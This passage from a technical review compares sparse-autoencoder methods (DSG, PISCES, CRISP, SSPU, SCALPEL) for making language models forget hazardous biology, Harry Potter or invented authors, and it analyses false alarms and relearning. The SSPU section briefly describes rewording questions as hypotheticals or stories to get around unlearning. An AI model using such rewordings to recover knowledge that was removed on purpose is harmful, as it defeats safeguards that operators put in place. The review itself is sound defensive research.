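Muhamed and colleagues wanted a better trigger than a single active feature, so their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), checks whether the query as a whole concerns the target. They tested it on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary at layer 3. The best settings for biology were 20 features and a clamp value of −500.

Preparation takes four steps:

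1. Compute each feature's average squared activation on the forget set and on the retain set.
2. Divide the first average by the second, and keep the features in the top 5 percent.
3. Of these, select the 20 with the highest average on the forget set.
4. For each retain text, compute the share of tokens at which at least one of the 20 fires. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these shares.

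DSG computes the same share for each query. If the share is above the threshold, DSG sets all 20 features to −500 at every token. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

The use of squared activations comes from *Fisher information*, a measure of how sharply the likelihood of some data responds to a small change in a parameter. Suppose the SAE's copying errors are random noise of equal variance s² in each of the vector's D dimensions. The Fisher information for a feature's decoder direction is then

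(D / s²) × average of z²

D and s are the same for every feature, so ranking features by Fisher information gives the same order as ranking them by average squared activation, which is quick to compute.

A feature can be very active without affecting what the model writes, so Muhamed and colleagues add a second argument. If the output responds linearly to each feature, the effect of zeroing a feature is proportional to a × (average of z²), where a measures how sensitive the output is to that feature. The value of a differs between features, and nobody has measured it. The argument supports step 2, because a cancels out when DSG divides a feature's forget score by its own retain score, but a doesn't cancel in step 3, which compares different features.

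The argument also concerns zeroing, whereas DSG clamps to −500. According to the paper's appendix, z² must then become (z + 500)². A feature with an activation of 10 then gets 260,100 and an inactive one gets 250,000, so activation hardly matters. The experiments support the selection method better than this argument does. When both methods used the same clamp values and clamped without first testing the query, clamping features selected by squared activation reduced accuracy on the biology questions by 8 percent more, on average, than clamping features selected by frequency.

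### How much DSG removes

Muhamed and colleagues compared DSG with six other methods on the biology questions and on a similar set about cybersecurity. They used only questions that the original model answered correctly under every ordering, so the original model scores 100 percent. They tuned each method to forget as much as possible while keeping at least 99 percent of the model's accuracy on general questions. The table shows five of the seven methods. *Static clamping* is the method of Farrell and colleagues.

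| Method | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| NPO | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Static clamping | 59.2% | 52.7% |
| DSG | 29.6% | 26.7% |

Guessing would give 25 percent, so DSG removed nearly all the knowledge that this test can detect. RMU beat static clamping in biology, as Farrell and colleagues also found, but static clamping beat RMU in cybersecurity.

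Much of the improvement comes from the test on the query. With static clamping, values more negative than −100 removed the biology knowledge but also lowered accuracy on general questions. With the test, any value from −100 to −500 worked about equally well when DSG used 10 or 20 features, because most harmless queries were not clamped.

In an experiment without a forget or retain set, Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 features by searching Neuronpedia for "Biology". The method still beat RMU and static clamping, but they had to try several thresholds. The best were 60 percent for biology and 20 percent for cybersecurity. A label search would be a convenient way to find a famous person's features, but someone would still have to set the threshold without knowing which value is right.

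The general questions again leave out the subjects most likely to suffer. Those in the biology test included none on biology, and for the cybersecurity test, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the computer science questions with biology ones. Clamping twenty features that respond to biology in general could therefore make the model useless for ordinary biology without affecting its score on the biology test's general questions.

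The version of the paper revised in October 2026 also tests books and news articles, but not individual people. The books are the Harry Potter novels, from the MUSE benchmark. Muhamed and colleagues first trained the model on the books for five rounds, so it was partly forgetting things it had just learned. DSG lowered its score for knowledge of the books from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the retain set rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. DSG reduced word-for-word reproduction of passages by less than half, from 15.8 to 8.7. NPO and RMU lowered the knowledge score only to 28.2 and 32.6. DSG's results are far stronger than those of the two zeroing projects, but the experiment targeted the text of a whole series and did not try to remove one character while keeping the others.

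### Why a person is harder to detect than a topic

DSG clamps when the share of tokens that activate the target's features exceeds a threshold. This suits technical writing, but a person's name may take up only a couple of tokens, so the share depends on the length of the query. Suppose the threshold is 2 percent. If two of a question's six tokens activate an Einstein feature, the share is 33 percent, and DSG clamps. If the user pastes 594 tokens about cookery in front of the same question, the share falls to 0.3 percent, and the model answers as usual.

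Muhamed and colleagues prove that their trigger does better than static clamping only if no text about the target has a share between zero and the threshold. They add that without this condition, the test on the query can also reduce forgetting. Passing mentions of a person violate the condition.

Short queries also cause false alarms. Suppose the selected features fire at random on 5 percent of ordinary tokens. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the share of tokens that trigger a feature stays close to 5 percent, so a threshold of about 6.1 percent gives false alarms on 5 percent of texts. A 20-token question exceeds this threshold if two or more of its tokens trigger a feature, which happens 26 percent of the time. Real features don't fire independently, but the calculation suggests that the retain texts used to set the threshold should be about as long as users' queries.

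The closest test of conditional editing on people uses fictional authors and doesn't use an SAE. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) uses TOFU, a benchmark in which the model first learns about fictional writers and then must forget some of them. The method uses a separate small model to convert each query into a vector, then compares that vector with clusters of text about the targets. If the query is similar enough to a cluster, the method rotates the main model's activations away from a direction computed for that cluster. Across six combinations of Llama model and forget set, the general ability score stayed within 0.01 of its original value. Applying one fixed direction to every query instead reduced that score to zero in the smallest model.

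To test whether detecting the right queries is enough, Turani and colleagues kept the same trigger but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. The forgetting score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.13 and 0.14 on the two forget sets, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the rotation. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the true answer, which an instruction to refuse hardly changes. A trigger and a refusal may be sufficient for an operator who only wants to stop the model from answering questions about a person. No such control has been published for DSG, so it is unclear how much its clamp adds to its trigger beyond making the answers wrong.

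### Relearning and repeated requests

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether knowledge returns after further training. They fine-tuned the models on the biology questions themselves for ten rounds, which is harsher than a usual relearning test. The RMU model recovered quickly and ended up more accurate than the original model after the same training. When they applied DSG to the original model after training, accuracy rose slowly. When DSG was active during training, accuracy stayed near the level of guessing for about six rounds and then began to recover. An RMU model with DSG added resisted relearning best, and its accuracy stayed near 25 percent throughout.

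Their explanation is that fine-tuning changed the model's weights but left its activations pointing in nearly the same directions, so the SAE features still fired on the subject. The experiment assumes that the operator controls the model and keeps DSG running while customers fine-tune it. It therefore measures how well DSG keeps blocking the knowledge, and the slow rise in accuracy shows that the blocking gradually weakens. At a tenth of the learning rate, accuracy barely changed for any of the models, including the one with RMU, so a result from one learning rate is weak evidence of durability.

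Requests to forget people would arrive one after another, so Muhamed and colleagues divided the news articles into four parts and removed them in turn. One version of DSG recalculated its 20 features from all the forget text so far, and another added a new set of features for each request. With both versions, the model continued to forget the targets and retain the rest, while fine-tuning methods got worse with each request. Turani and colleagues report that their method handled ten requests in a row.

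Neither number is close to the number of requests a public service might receive. Suppose each feature fires independently on 0.1 percent of ordinary tokens. With 20 features, about 2 percent of ordinary tokens activate at least one. That figure rises to 8 percent after four requests with 20 new features each, and to 86 percent after 100 requests, when the trigger can barely distinguish ordinary text from text about the targets. DSG would raise its threshold to keep false alarms at 5 percent, and most questions about the 100 people would then fall below it. Keeping a separate trigger for each person would avoid this, but the false alarms of 100 triggers would add up.

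### False alarms when the target is rare

In the biology tests, the experimenters chose what share of the questions concerned the target. In ordinary use, questions about any one person are rare, so the same false-alarm rate would make a larger share of the alarms false. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose a service receives a million queries, of which 10 concern the person. The trigger catches all 10 and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It then also fires on

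0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

unrelated queries. For every query it alters correctly, it alters 1,000 by mistake. With DSG's threshold at the 95th percentile, the false-alarm rate is about 5 percent by design, at least on text like the retain set, and the number of unrelated queries rises to 50,000. For the news articles, Muhamed and colleagues used the 90th percentile, which would mean 100,000.

For even half of the altered queries to concern the person, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001 percent (one in 100,000). Setting a threshold that precisely would take several hundred thousand retain texts, because a smaller collection would contain hardly any texts above it. Such a strict threshold would also miss more of the 10 queries about the person.

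The errors would be more common in queries about people who share features with the person being forgotten, because those features can set off the trigger. A surname feature responds to everyone with that surname, much as the early "Harry" feature apparently responds to both Harry Potter and Prince Harry. A feature for physicists responds to any physicist. The next table divides the same million queries into groups, again with invented rates.

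| Queries about | Number | Trigger fires on | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Others with the same surname | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Others in the same profession | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Anything else | 977,990 | 1% | 9,780 |

The number of unrelated queries altered rises from 10,000 to about 15,000. The effect on people with the same surname is worse than this total suggests, because the model now gives a damaged answer to 60 percent of questions about them. Testing on a retain set of random Wikipedia articles would barely reveal this, because the two groups make up only 2.2 percent of the queries and the overall false-alarm rate would still be only 1.5 percent.

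*Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) identifies the main limitation of SAE unlearning. Features that fire on the target are easy to find, but it is hard to find ones that also stay weak on the background the target shares with everything else. An experimenter could start by setting the threshold using questions about namesakes and colleagues. DSG counts a token when any selected feature fires, but a trigger for a person could instead require the surname and profession features to fire in the same query. That would spare most namesakes and most other physicists, but it would miss any question that gives only the surname, such as "Where was Einstein born?"

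## Editing Harry Potter features out of the weights

A clamp is extra code that runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. An experimenter has to change the weights themselves to make a downloadable model forget someone.

Three methods from 2025 use SAE features to remove knowledge from a model's weights. PISCES edits selected weights directly, while CRISP and SSPU fine-tune the model and use features to guide the training. Researchers tested PISCES on eleven subjects, including Harry Potter. CRISP was tested on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and Harry Potter, and SSPU only on cybersecurity. The Harry Potter tests targeted the whole series rather than the character, and none of the other subjects was a person.

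### How PISCES rewrites the weights

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, aimed PISCES at the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a part of every layer that seems to store much of a model's factual knowledge. In Gemma 2 2B, each layer's MLP has 9,216 units. Each unit has an activation a, which depends on the text, and a fixed vector v, which is part of the weights. At every token, the MLP adds this sum to the residual stream:

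output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₉₂₁₆v₉₂₁₆

If some of these vectors contain a Harry Potter feature, removing it from them changes the output whenever those units are active, without any extra code. An SAE trained on MLP outputs can look for the feature in the vectors, because the outputs are sums of them. PISCES takes five steps:

1. *Choose words.* The experimenter ranks the tokens in a text about the target by how distinctive they are and picks two to five by hand. A program then adds other spellings and tokens with similar meanings. For Greek culture, "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" grew into a list that included "Athenian" and "Griechenland".
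2. *Find features that promote those words.* The program scores every token in the vocabulary against each feature's direction. It keeps a feature if more than four of the tokens at the top or bottom of its ranking are on the list.
3. *Filter by hand.* Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept a feature whose top tokens were all forms of "Greek" or "Greece" and rejected one that mixed "Greece" with "Italians" and "Tajikistan". They also discarded any feature whose removal clearly lowered the model's score on MMLU.
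4. *Find the vectors that carry each feature.* The SAE measures how strongly each MLP vector contains the feature. If M is the highest value, PISCES selects every vector with a value of at least τM, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
5. *Set the feature negative.* PISCES changes the feature's value to −μM in each selected vector, decodes the result and writes it back into the weights.

If M = 2, τ = 0.5 and μ = 10, PISCES selects every vector with a value of at least 1 and changes that value to −20. The vector that most strongly promoted "Hogwarts" goes from 2 to −20, so it now suppresses the word ten times as strongly as it promoted it.

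A unit's activation can also be negative, and multiplying it by a negative feature would promote the target. PISCES therefore runs text about the target through the model, records the usual sign of each unit's activation, and reverses the edit for units that are usually negative.

PISCES replaces each vector it edits with the SAE's reconstruction of it, so the reconstruction error becomes a permanent change to the weights. It therefore edits only the vectors that contain a feature strongly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried values of μ from 4 to 50, so their results don't show whether setting features to zero in the weights would have been enough.

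### Results on eleven subjects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed one topic at a time from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The topics were Harry Potter, ancient Rome, baseball, golf, Greek culture, the Republic of Ireland, cannabis, gambling, guns, pornography and uranium. For each topic, they tried 100 settings per method and chose the one that performed best on a separate set of questions.

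In the main test, a language model graded answers to 50 open-ended questions per target. A second set of questions covered similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel when the target was Harry Potter. Competing methods included ELM, which trains the model towards a novice's predictions, and RMU, which pushes the model's activations in a random direction. The table gives averages over the eleven targets, as percentages of the unedited model's score.

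| Model | Method | Target | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

The margins of error are about 3 to 5 points for the target and 5 points for similar subjects. PISCES therefore removes about as much knowledge of the target as ELM on Gemma and as RMU on Llama. It preserves knowledge of similar subjects much better than ELM. Its lead over RMU on similar subjects is 7 points on Gemma, where the error bars overlap, and less than 1 point on Llama, well within the margin of error.

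The methods differed more clearly in the relearning results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues retrained each edited model on text about the target, taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o. Before retraining, they removed sentences that resembled answers to the test questions or from which another model could extract an answer. They checked a sample of the remaining paragraphs by hand and found no answers. Retraining restored most or all of the knowledge that ELM and RMU had suppressed. With PISCES, accuracy recovered only to between half and two-thirds of its original level.

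A low score after retraining can also reflect general damage. MEMIT, a method that edits individual facts in the MLP weights, scored 52.1 percent on Gemma, almost the same as PISCES. But MEMIT had also cut the score on similar subjects to 38 percent and the MMLU score to 57 percent, and a model this damaged may simply learn badly. PISCES left MMLU almost intact, so general damage is less likely to explain its result.

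The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ELM and RMU, whose forget set was a single Wikipedia article per target. PISCES also benefited from a person choosing its words and checking its features.

Applying PISCES to Gemma took about a fifth of the computation that ELM or RMU needed, not counting the training of the SAEs. The search through the features' vocabulary scores has to run only once, so each further target takes very little computation. That would suit a service with many requests to forget people, although these experiments didn't test the effect of making many such edits to a model at once.

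### What happened to Harry Potter

On Gemma, PISCES edited five Harry Potter features. One of them promoted "Weasley", "Hogwarts" and "Malfoy", along with "ffindor" and "therin", the ends of Gryffindor and Slytherin. It also promoted the German word for greetings and programming terms such as "WebControls". The next table compares the results for Harry Potter with the average for all eleven targets.

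| | Harry Potter | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Target questions | 4.5% | 14.3% |
| Similar subjects | 78.5% | 84.1% |
| MMLU | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| Target questions after retraining | 31.8% | 51.5% |

PISCES removed Harry Potter more thoroughly than most of the other targets, and less of the knowledge returned. However, the model also lost about a fifth of its accuracy on similar subjects, such as other fantasy and superhero stories.

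These percentages come from so few questions that a handful of different answers would have changed the result considerably. They are consistent with the model answering 22 of the 50 questions correctly at first, 1 after the edit and 7 after retraining, or with 44, 2 and 14 correct answers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked models edited with three different methods for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, which is Lucius. The PISCES model gave the wrong name, Lionel, in a fluent and confident answer. The RMU model's output described the question as a riddle, and the ELM model's output described it as a joke and included a string of punctuation marks.

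Other answers suggest how such errors arise. After PISCES removed the Republic of Ireland, Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked the model which Irish rock band was the country's best-selling act. The model restated the question as one about the UK and answered with the Beatles. After PISCES removed gambling, the model wrote about "legal grabbing". PISCES selects features for the words they promote, so the edit may stop the model from writing the key word when it repeats the question, leading it to write a related or similar-looking word and answer a different question. If the target were a person, the model might attribute someone else's life to them.

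### Whether good features predict good erasure

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also examined whether Gemma forgot a target more completely when the features matched it better. They gave each feature an alignment score of 1 if it represented the target itself and 0 if it represented something else. The uranium features scored 0 because they concerned nuclear matters in general. Across the eleven targets, average alignment correlated at −0.72 with the accuracy that remained after the edit, so the model tended to forget targets with better-matched features more completely.

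That correlation depends heavily on two targets, uranium and pornography, which had no aligned features and on which the model kept 37 and 40 percent of its accuracy. The published scores for the other nine targets give a correlation of +0.26. Most of the nine had perfect alignment, so they provide little evidence about intermediate cases. The result supports the narrower conclusion that PISCES works much less well when the dictionary has no feature for the target. The public dictionaries probably have no feature for most people.

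The more features PISCES edited, the lower the model's MMLU score tended to be, with a correlation of −0.64. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that reconstruction errors add up as more features are edited. Most of the correlation comes from one target, guns, which had the most features (17) and the lowest MMLU score (84.9 percent of the original). Without guns, the correlation shrinks to −0.17. Baseball had 13 features, and the model kept 99.8 percent of its MMLU score. Editing many features is therefore a risk, but the damage probably depends on which features they are. Removing a person spread over many features might harm the model's general performance, particularly if those features also serve other subjects.

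Well-matched features didn't make the forgetting last. All the features for golf and baseball matched their targets, and the edits cut accuracy to 3.8 percent for golf and 13.6 percent for baseball. After retraining, accuracy returned to about 77 percent for both. The Harry Potter features matched less cleanly, yet much less of that knowledge returned.

### Fine-tuning the model to keep features quiet

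*CRISP* chooses features automatically. It compares how often each feature fires on target text and retain text and takes the ones with the largest differences. From these, it keeps the features whose total activation is at least three times as high on the target text. It does this separately at several layers and then fine-tunes the model with LoRA, a technique that trains small additions to the weights. The loss is

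L = 0.01 × L_unlearn + 0.99 × L_retain + 0.01 × L_coherence

L_unlearn falls as the chosen features become less active on target text. L_retain keeps the model's vectors on retain text close to the originals. L_coherence does the same at the last layer for 20 harmless sentences about the target's subject, to keep the model fluent on that subject.

CRISP could have an advantage over PISCES when people share a name. It trains the model to suppress a feature in one kind of text and keep it working in another, whereas PISCES changes a unit's vector for every text in which the unit is active. In principle, CRISP could suppress a feature for "Harry" in text about wizards but leave it active in text about the royal family. The retain set would have to include text about the royal family, and nobody has tested this.

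CRISP lowered Gemma's accuracy on hazardous biology from 55.3 to 29.7 percent, but on ordinary biology only from 55.3 to 54.5 percent. RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous biology slightly further, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary biology to 48.8 percent. Not all the features CRISP edited were obviously about biology. Of the ten most prominent, one had a label about flowers and another had a label about financial crises, but the researchers found that the first also fired on text about viral replication and the second on reports of poisoning and terrorism.

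The Harry Potter test evaluated the base versions of the two models with multiple-choice questions. A language model rated the fluency of their generated text on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Method | Harry Potter | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 63.1% | 48.9% | 0.64 |
| Gemma | ELM | 27.1% | 38.2% | 0.10 |
| Gemma | RMU | 29.7% | 45.2% | 0.42 |
| Gemma | CRISP | 25.7% | 44.8% | 0.68 |
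| Llama | None | 74.2% | 66.0% | 0.90 |
| Llama | ELM | 32.7% | 58.4% | 0.26 |
| Llama | RMU | 34.2% | 61.2% | 0.82 |
| Llama | CRISP | 29.5% | 60.6% | 0.64 |

CRISP removed the most Harry Potter knowledge from both models, but on Llama, RMU kept the text more fluent and had the better overall score. CRISP also lowered MMLU scores by 4 to 5 points, compared with less than a point in the biology test. Unlike the biology test, the Harry Potter test had no questions on neighbouring subjects, so it doesn't show whether the model still knew other fantasy novels.

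### Using features to direct the weight changes

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SSPU, a modified form of RMU. SSPU ranks features by how active they are on the forget set. The directions of the highest-ranked features define a subspace relevant to the target, and those of the lowest-ranked features define an irrelevant one. SSPU projects RMU's random vector into the irrelevant subspace before pushing the model's activations towards it, so that the push shouldn't point towards anything connected with the target. It also penalises weight changes outside the relevant subspace, which should protect other knowledge.

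Wang and colleagues tested the method on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. For comparison, they steered the model with a single cybersecurity feature at a strength of −200.

| Method | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 56.8% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 39.8% |
| One feature | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 42.1% |

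Random guessing scores 25 percent, so RMU was within about 2 points of complete forgetting by this measure. Part of SSPU's 3.2-point lead comes from scoring below chance, which isn't evidence of further forgetting. Its better result in mathematics is more useful. The single-feature edit was a weak baseline because it was applied without checking whether a text was about cybersecurity.

Wang and colleagues also reworded the questions to try to get around the unlearning, for example as hypothetical scenarios or short stories. On these questions, the model with the single-feature edit scored 33 to 42 percent, around the original level, while the SSPU model scored 25 percent or less.

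The features' contribution is less clear. Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as orthogonal to the relevant directions, but their procedure makes directions orthogonal only within each subspace. They used 1,024 features. If that is the number in each subspace, two unrelated subspaces of this size in a 2,304-dimensional space would overlap heavily, with a vector from one having on average 44 percent (1,024/2,304) of its squared length in the other. Running the method with two random subspaces of the same size would show whether the choice of features matters.

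### Knowledge left in the token vectors

The papers that introduced CRISP and SSPU didn't include relearning tests, but Suslik, Shafran and Geva ran one on CRISP in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026). They used 18 targets, including Harry Potter and the other ten from the PISCES experiments, and retrained the edited models on text that didn't contain the answers. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

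| Method | Gemma, edited | Gemma, retrained | Llama, edited | Llama, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43% | 56% | 23% | 70% |
| CRISP | 33% | 55% | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29% | 42% | 27% | 52% |

The unedited models scored 73 and 84 percent. CRISP's forgetting was therefore no more durable than RMU's, and on Llama most of the knowledge came back. Targeting SAE features during fine-tuning evidently doesn't ensure that the forgetting lasts.

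Suslik and Geva had also worked on PISCES, but they left it out of the main comparison because it targets what a model writes and does poorly on multiple-choice questions. PISCES resisted relearning better than ELM and RMU did, but that was measured with open-ended questions, so these results can't show whether it is more durable than CRISP.

They attribute the recovery to the embeddings, the starting vectors that the model looks up for each token, which methods such as RMU and CRISP do not address. If the vector for "Hogwarts" still has a component related to Harry Potter, retraining can build on it. EMBER, the addition in the last row of the table, removes such components. It uses matrix factorisation instead of an SAE to break the token vectors down into shared directions, and selects the directions that belong to the target. It then subtracts them from the vectors of tokens that occur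 in the target text but not in a neutral sample. In Gemma, this changed the vectors of at most 86 tokens per target.

A control experiment supports this explanation. EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy to 46 percent. When Suslik and colleagues instead added random noise to the same token vectors, scaled to the size of EMBER's edits, accuracy fell only to 77 percent. The larger drop therefore depended on the direction of EMBER's edits, not just their size.

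### Names made of common words

Like Eldan and Russinovich's method, PISCES relies on distinctive words, and a real person may have none. To make a model forget the golfer Tiger Woods, an experimenter might start a list with "Tiger" and "Woods". The automatic step would add similar tokens, probably including other animals and words for forests. A feature for tigers could then pass the test by having more than four tokens on the list, and the experimenter would have to reject it by hand.

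The other distinctive words in Woods's biography are mostly about golf, so a search based on them would find golf features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues edited nine of these when they removed golf as a whole. Editing golf features to remove Woods might stop the model from answering questions about him, but it would also make the model forget every other golfer.

A dictionary may also have a feature for a name but none for the person. Wang and colleagues list a feature that responds to "Jones" among those least related to cybersecurity. Removing it to make the model forget one Jones could also affect what the model knows about every other Jones. A conditional clamp can check whether the rest of the query fits the person, but once PISCES has rewritten a vector, the change applies to every query.

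As a partial safeguard, EMBER does not edit a token that also occurs in the neutral sample of 300 Wikipedia sentences. If the target were Theresa May, a former British prime minister, that sample would almost certainly mention the month, so EMBER would not edit "May". This protects dates but leaves half of her name untouched. A less common word could be missing from the sample by chance and lose part of its ordinary meaning. After Suslik and colleagues removed Valentine's Day from Llama with EMBER and a related edit to the MLP weights, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but when they asked for a romantic movie, it repeated itself in a loop.

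They also used this combination to remove Harry Potter from Gemma by editing the token "Harry". The model no longer recognised the main character of the series, but it correctly identified Prince Harry as the Duke of Sussex. This is a rare check on a living person who shares the target's first name, although it consists of a single prompt.

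## Forgetting invented authors with a dictionary trained for the purpose

Public dictionaries probably have no feature for most people, so making a model forget an ordinary person may require training a dictionary with that person in mind. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, published in September 2026, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji did this for a group of invented authors. Their method, SCALPEL, treats each author as a separate target, which makes it the closest test so far of removing individuals with SAE features. Its features were far more specific than those of an ordinary SAE, but the method did about as well as fine-tuning, and several authors shared features.

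### Two hundred authors who never existed

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, fine-tuned a language model on them, and tested whether unlearning methods could make the model forget some of them. The researchers had private individuals in mind, such as someone who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They question what forgetting would mean for presidents and pop stars, who appear throughout the training text.

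GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author. In a trial run, it gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "tides" and "shadows". So Maini and colleagues specified details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books. After Llama 2 7B was trained on the 4,000 questions and answers for five passes, its answers contained 98 percent of the wording of the correct ones, up from 36 percent before training. The 36 percent is probably so high because the answers repeat much of the question.

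The ideal model for comparison is one that was never trained on the forget set. Experimenters can easily build this *retain-only model* when the authors are invented, because the facts about them occur nowhere else. They only have to fine-tune a second copy of the model on the remaining authors. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors, and researchers call the three versions forget01, forget05 and forget10, after the percentage of authors removed.

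To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues compute a *truth ratio* for each question:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of the right answer, reworded)

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer, and the right answer is reworded because fine-tuning may have made the original sentence unusually probable. For example, one question asks which genre an author called Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong ones is romance. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average, R is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. A model that wasn't trained on text about her should give right and wrong answers more similar probabilities, so its R should be closer to 1.

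The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retain-only model. A low p-value means the two sets of ratios are detectably different, so the unlearning has failed. A high p-value is weaker evidence of success, especially with a small forget set, because a difference is harder to detect with few questions. A separate utility score covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

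All four fine-tuning methods in the original study did badly. When they had to remove only two authors, the p-value for Llama 2 never rose above 0.01. With more authors, some methods reached high p-values, but only by making the model unusable. When gradient difference removed ten authors, the model's answers about the other invented authors got much worse, its answers about real authors worsened less, and its answers about general facts hardly changed.

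*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) provides shared code for running unlearning benchmarks, and Zehavi and colleagues used that code for their evaluation.

However, the model learns each of TOFU's invented authors from 20 tidy questions at the end of its training, whereas facts about a real person are scattered through many kinds of text. The invented authors also have no connection with one another, so a good score on the retained authors is weak evidence that forgetting a real person would preserve what the model knows about their family or field. A model that forgets Einstein, for example, should still know his colleagues.

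### Why an ordinary dictionary can miss one author

Zehavi and colleagues blame how SAEs are trained, because a concept that accounts for little of the variation in the model's vectors does little to improve the SAE's copy of them.

To make this precise, they write each vector as a sum of components, one per concept:

h = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_J

The *energy* of a concept, E_j, is the average squared length of its component. Let C_j be the share of that energy the SAE captures. The reconstruction loss is then

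L_rec = E₁(1 − C₁) + E₂(1 − C₂) + … + E_J(1 − C_J)

If the background has an energy of 329 and one author has an energy of 1, capturing one more percent of the background lowers the loss by 3.29, while capturing everything about the author lowers it by only 1. An SAE with limited capacity will therefore tend to use it on the background.

The formula assumes that the components average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, and that the SAE's copy divides into one estimate per concept, with uncorrelated errors. The products of errors in different concepts then average to zero when the squared error is expanded, leaving only the sum above. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real model. One author's component, for instance, appears only in text about authors, so it is correlated with the component for authors in general. Zehavi and colleagues therefore present the formula as explaining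 what training rewards, and do not claim that it proves what a trained SAE will miss.

They also measured the imbalance in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, at the fourth layer from the end. The three directions along which vectors for retained authors and Wikipedia text varied most had a combined energy of 3,787,695. After they removed these directions from the vectors for the forget set, the three strongest remaining directions had an energy of 11,517, about 329 times less.

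That figure is only a rough guide to how hard it is to find one author. The remainder includes grammar, topics and everything else outside the three strongest background directions, so the part specific to an author could be much smaller. But the imbalance in the SAE's training data may also have been smaller, because Zehavi and colleagues first rescaled each of the vector's 1,536 dimensions to a variance of about 1. That gives a total energy of roughly 1,536, so the three directions' energy of 3.8 million must have been measured before rescaling. In many language models, a few dimensions with very large values account for much of the raw variance, and rescaling would shrink them.

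### Training features on one author at a time

SCALPEL changes the training so that an SAE gains something by representing the author. It works in five steps:

1. *Rewrite the facts.* A language model turns each question about an author into other forms using 16 templates, including short biographies, encyclopaedia passages and questions that combine several facts. A translation model then puts the text into French, Spanish or German and back. Names, dates, titles and relationships stay the same.
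2. *Record the activations.* The fine-tuned model reads all the versions, and each token's vector gets a label for the author it came from.
3. *Train the SAE with an extra loss.* This loss rewards similar feature activations for tokens from the same author and different ones for background text.
4. *Score the features.* The experimenter keeps those that are much more active on an author than on the background.
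5. *Subtract them.* While the model runs, the selected features' contributions are multiplied by a strength α and taken away from the original vector.

The extra loss in step 3 is a *contrastive loss*. For one token from an author, it is

ℓ = −log(A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻))

A⁺ is the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over other tokens from the same author, and A⁻ is the same sum over background tokens. Similarity is the cosine similarity between two tokens' lists of feature activations, and τ is a constant, set to 0.1 in one of the best versions. With one token of each kind and a similarity of 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.69. If the similarity is 0.9 to the author's token and 0.2 to the background token, the loss falls below 0.001.

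Every token in a passage has the author's label, even a word like "the", so the loss encourages features that stay active throughout a text about the author. This could help with conditional clamping, which is limited because a person's name may take up only a couple of tokens in a long query.

The full SCALPEL method also divides the dictionary into two blocks, one for what the authors and the background have in common and one for what distinguishes an author. It can remove features only from the second block. Zehavi and colleagues also tested a simpler contrastive SAE with a single block.

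The score in step 4 is a measure of selectivity:

s = (average activation on the author) / (average activation on the background + ε)

The method first multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder direction, so the score reflects how much the feature adds to the vector. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If no feature reaches the threshold for an author, the method selects the highest-scoring feature.

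The final step is the scaled subtraction used in earlier SAE work, with the features converted back to the model's original scale. Zehavi and colleagues edit the original vector because replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's performance on retained authors and Wikipedia text even before they removed any features. They subtract every selected feature wherever it fires, without separately testing whether a query concerns an author to be forgotten.

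### How much a selective feature can disturb other text

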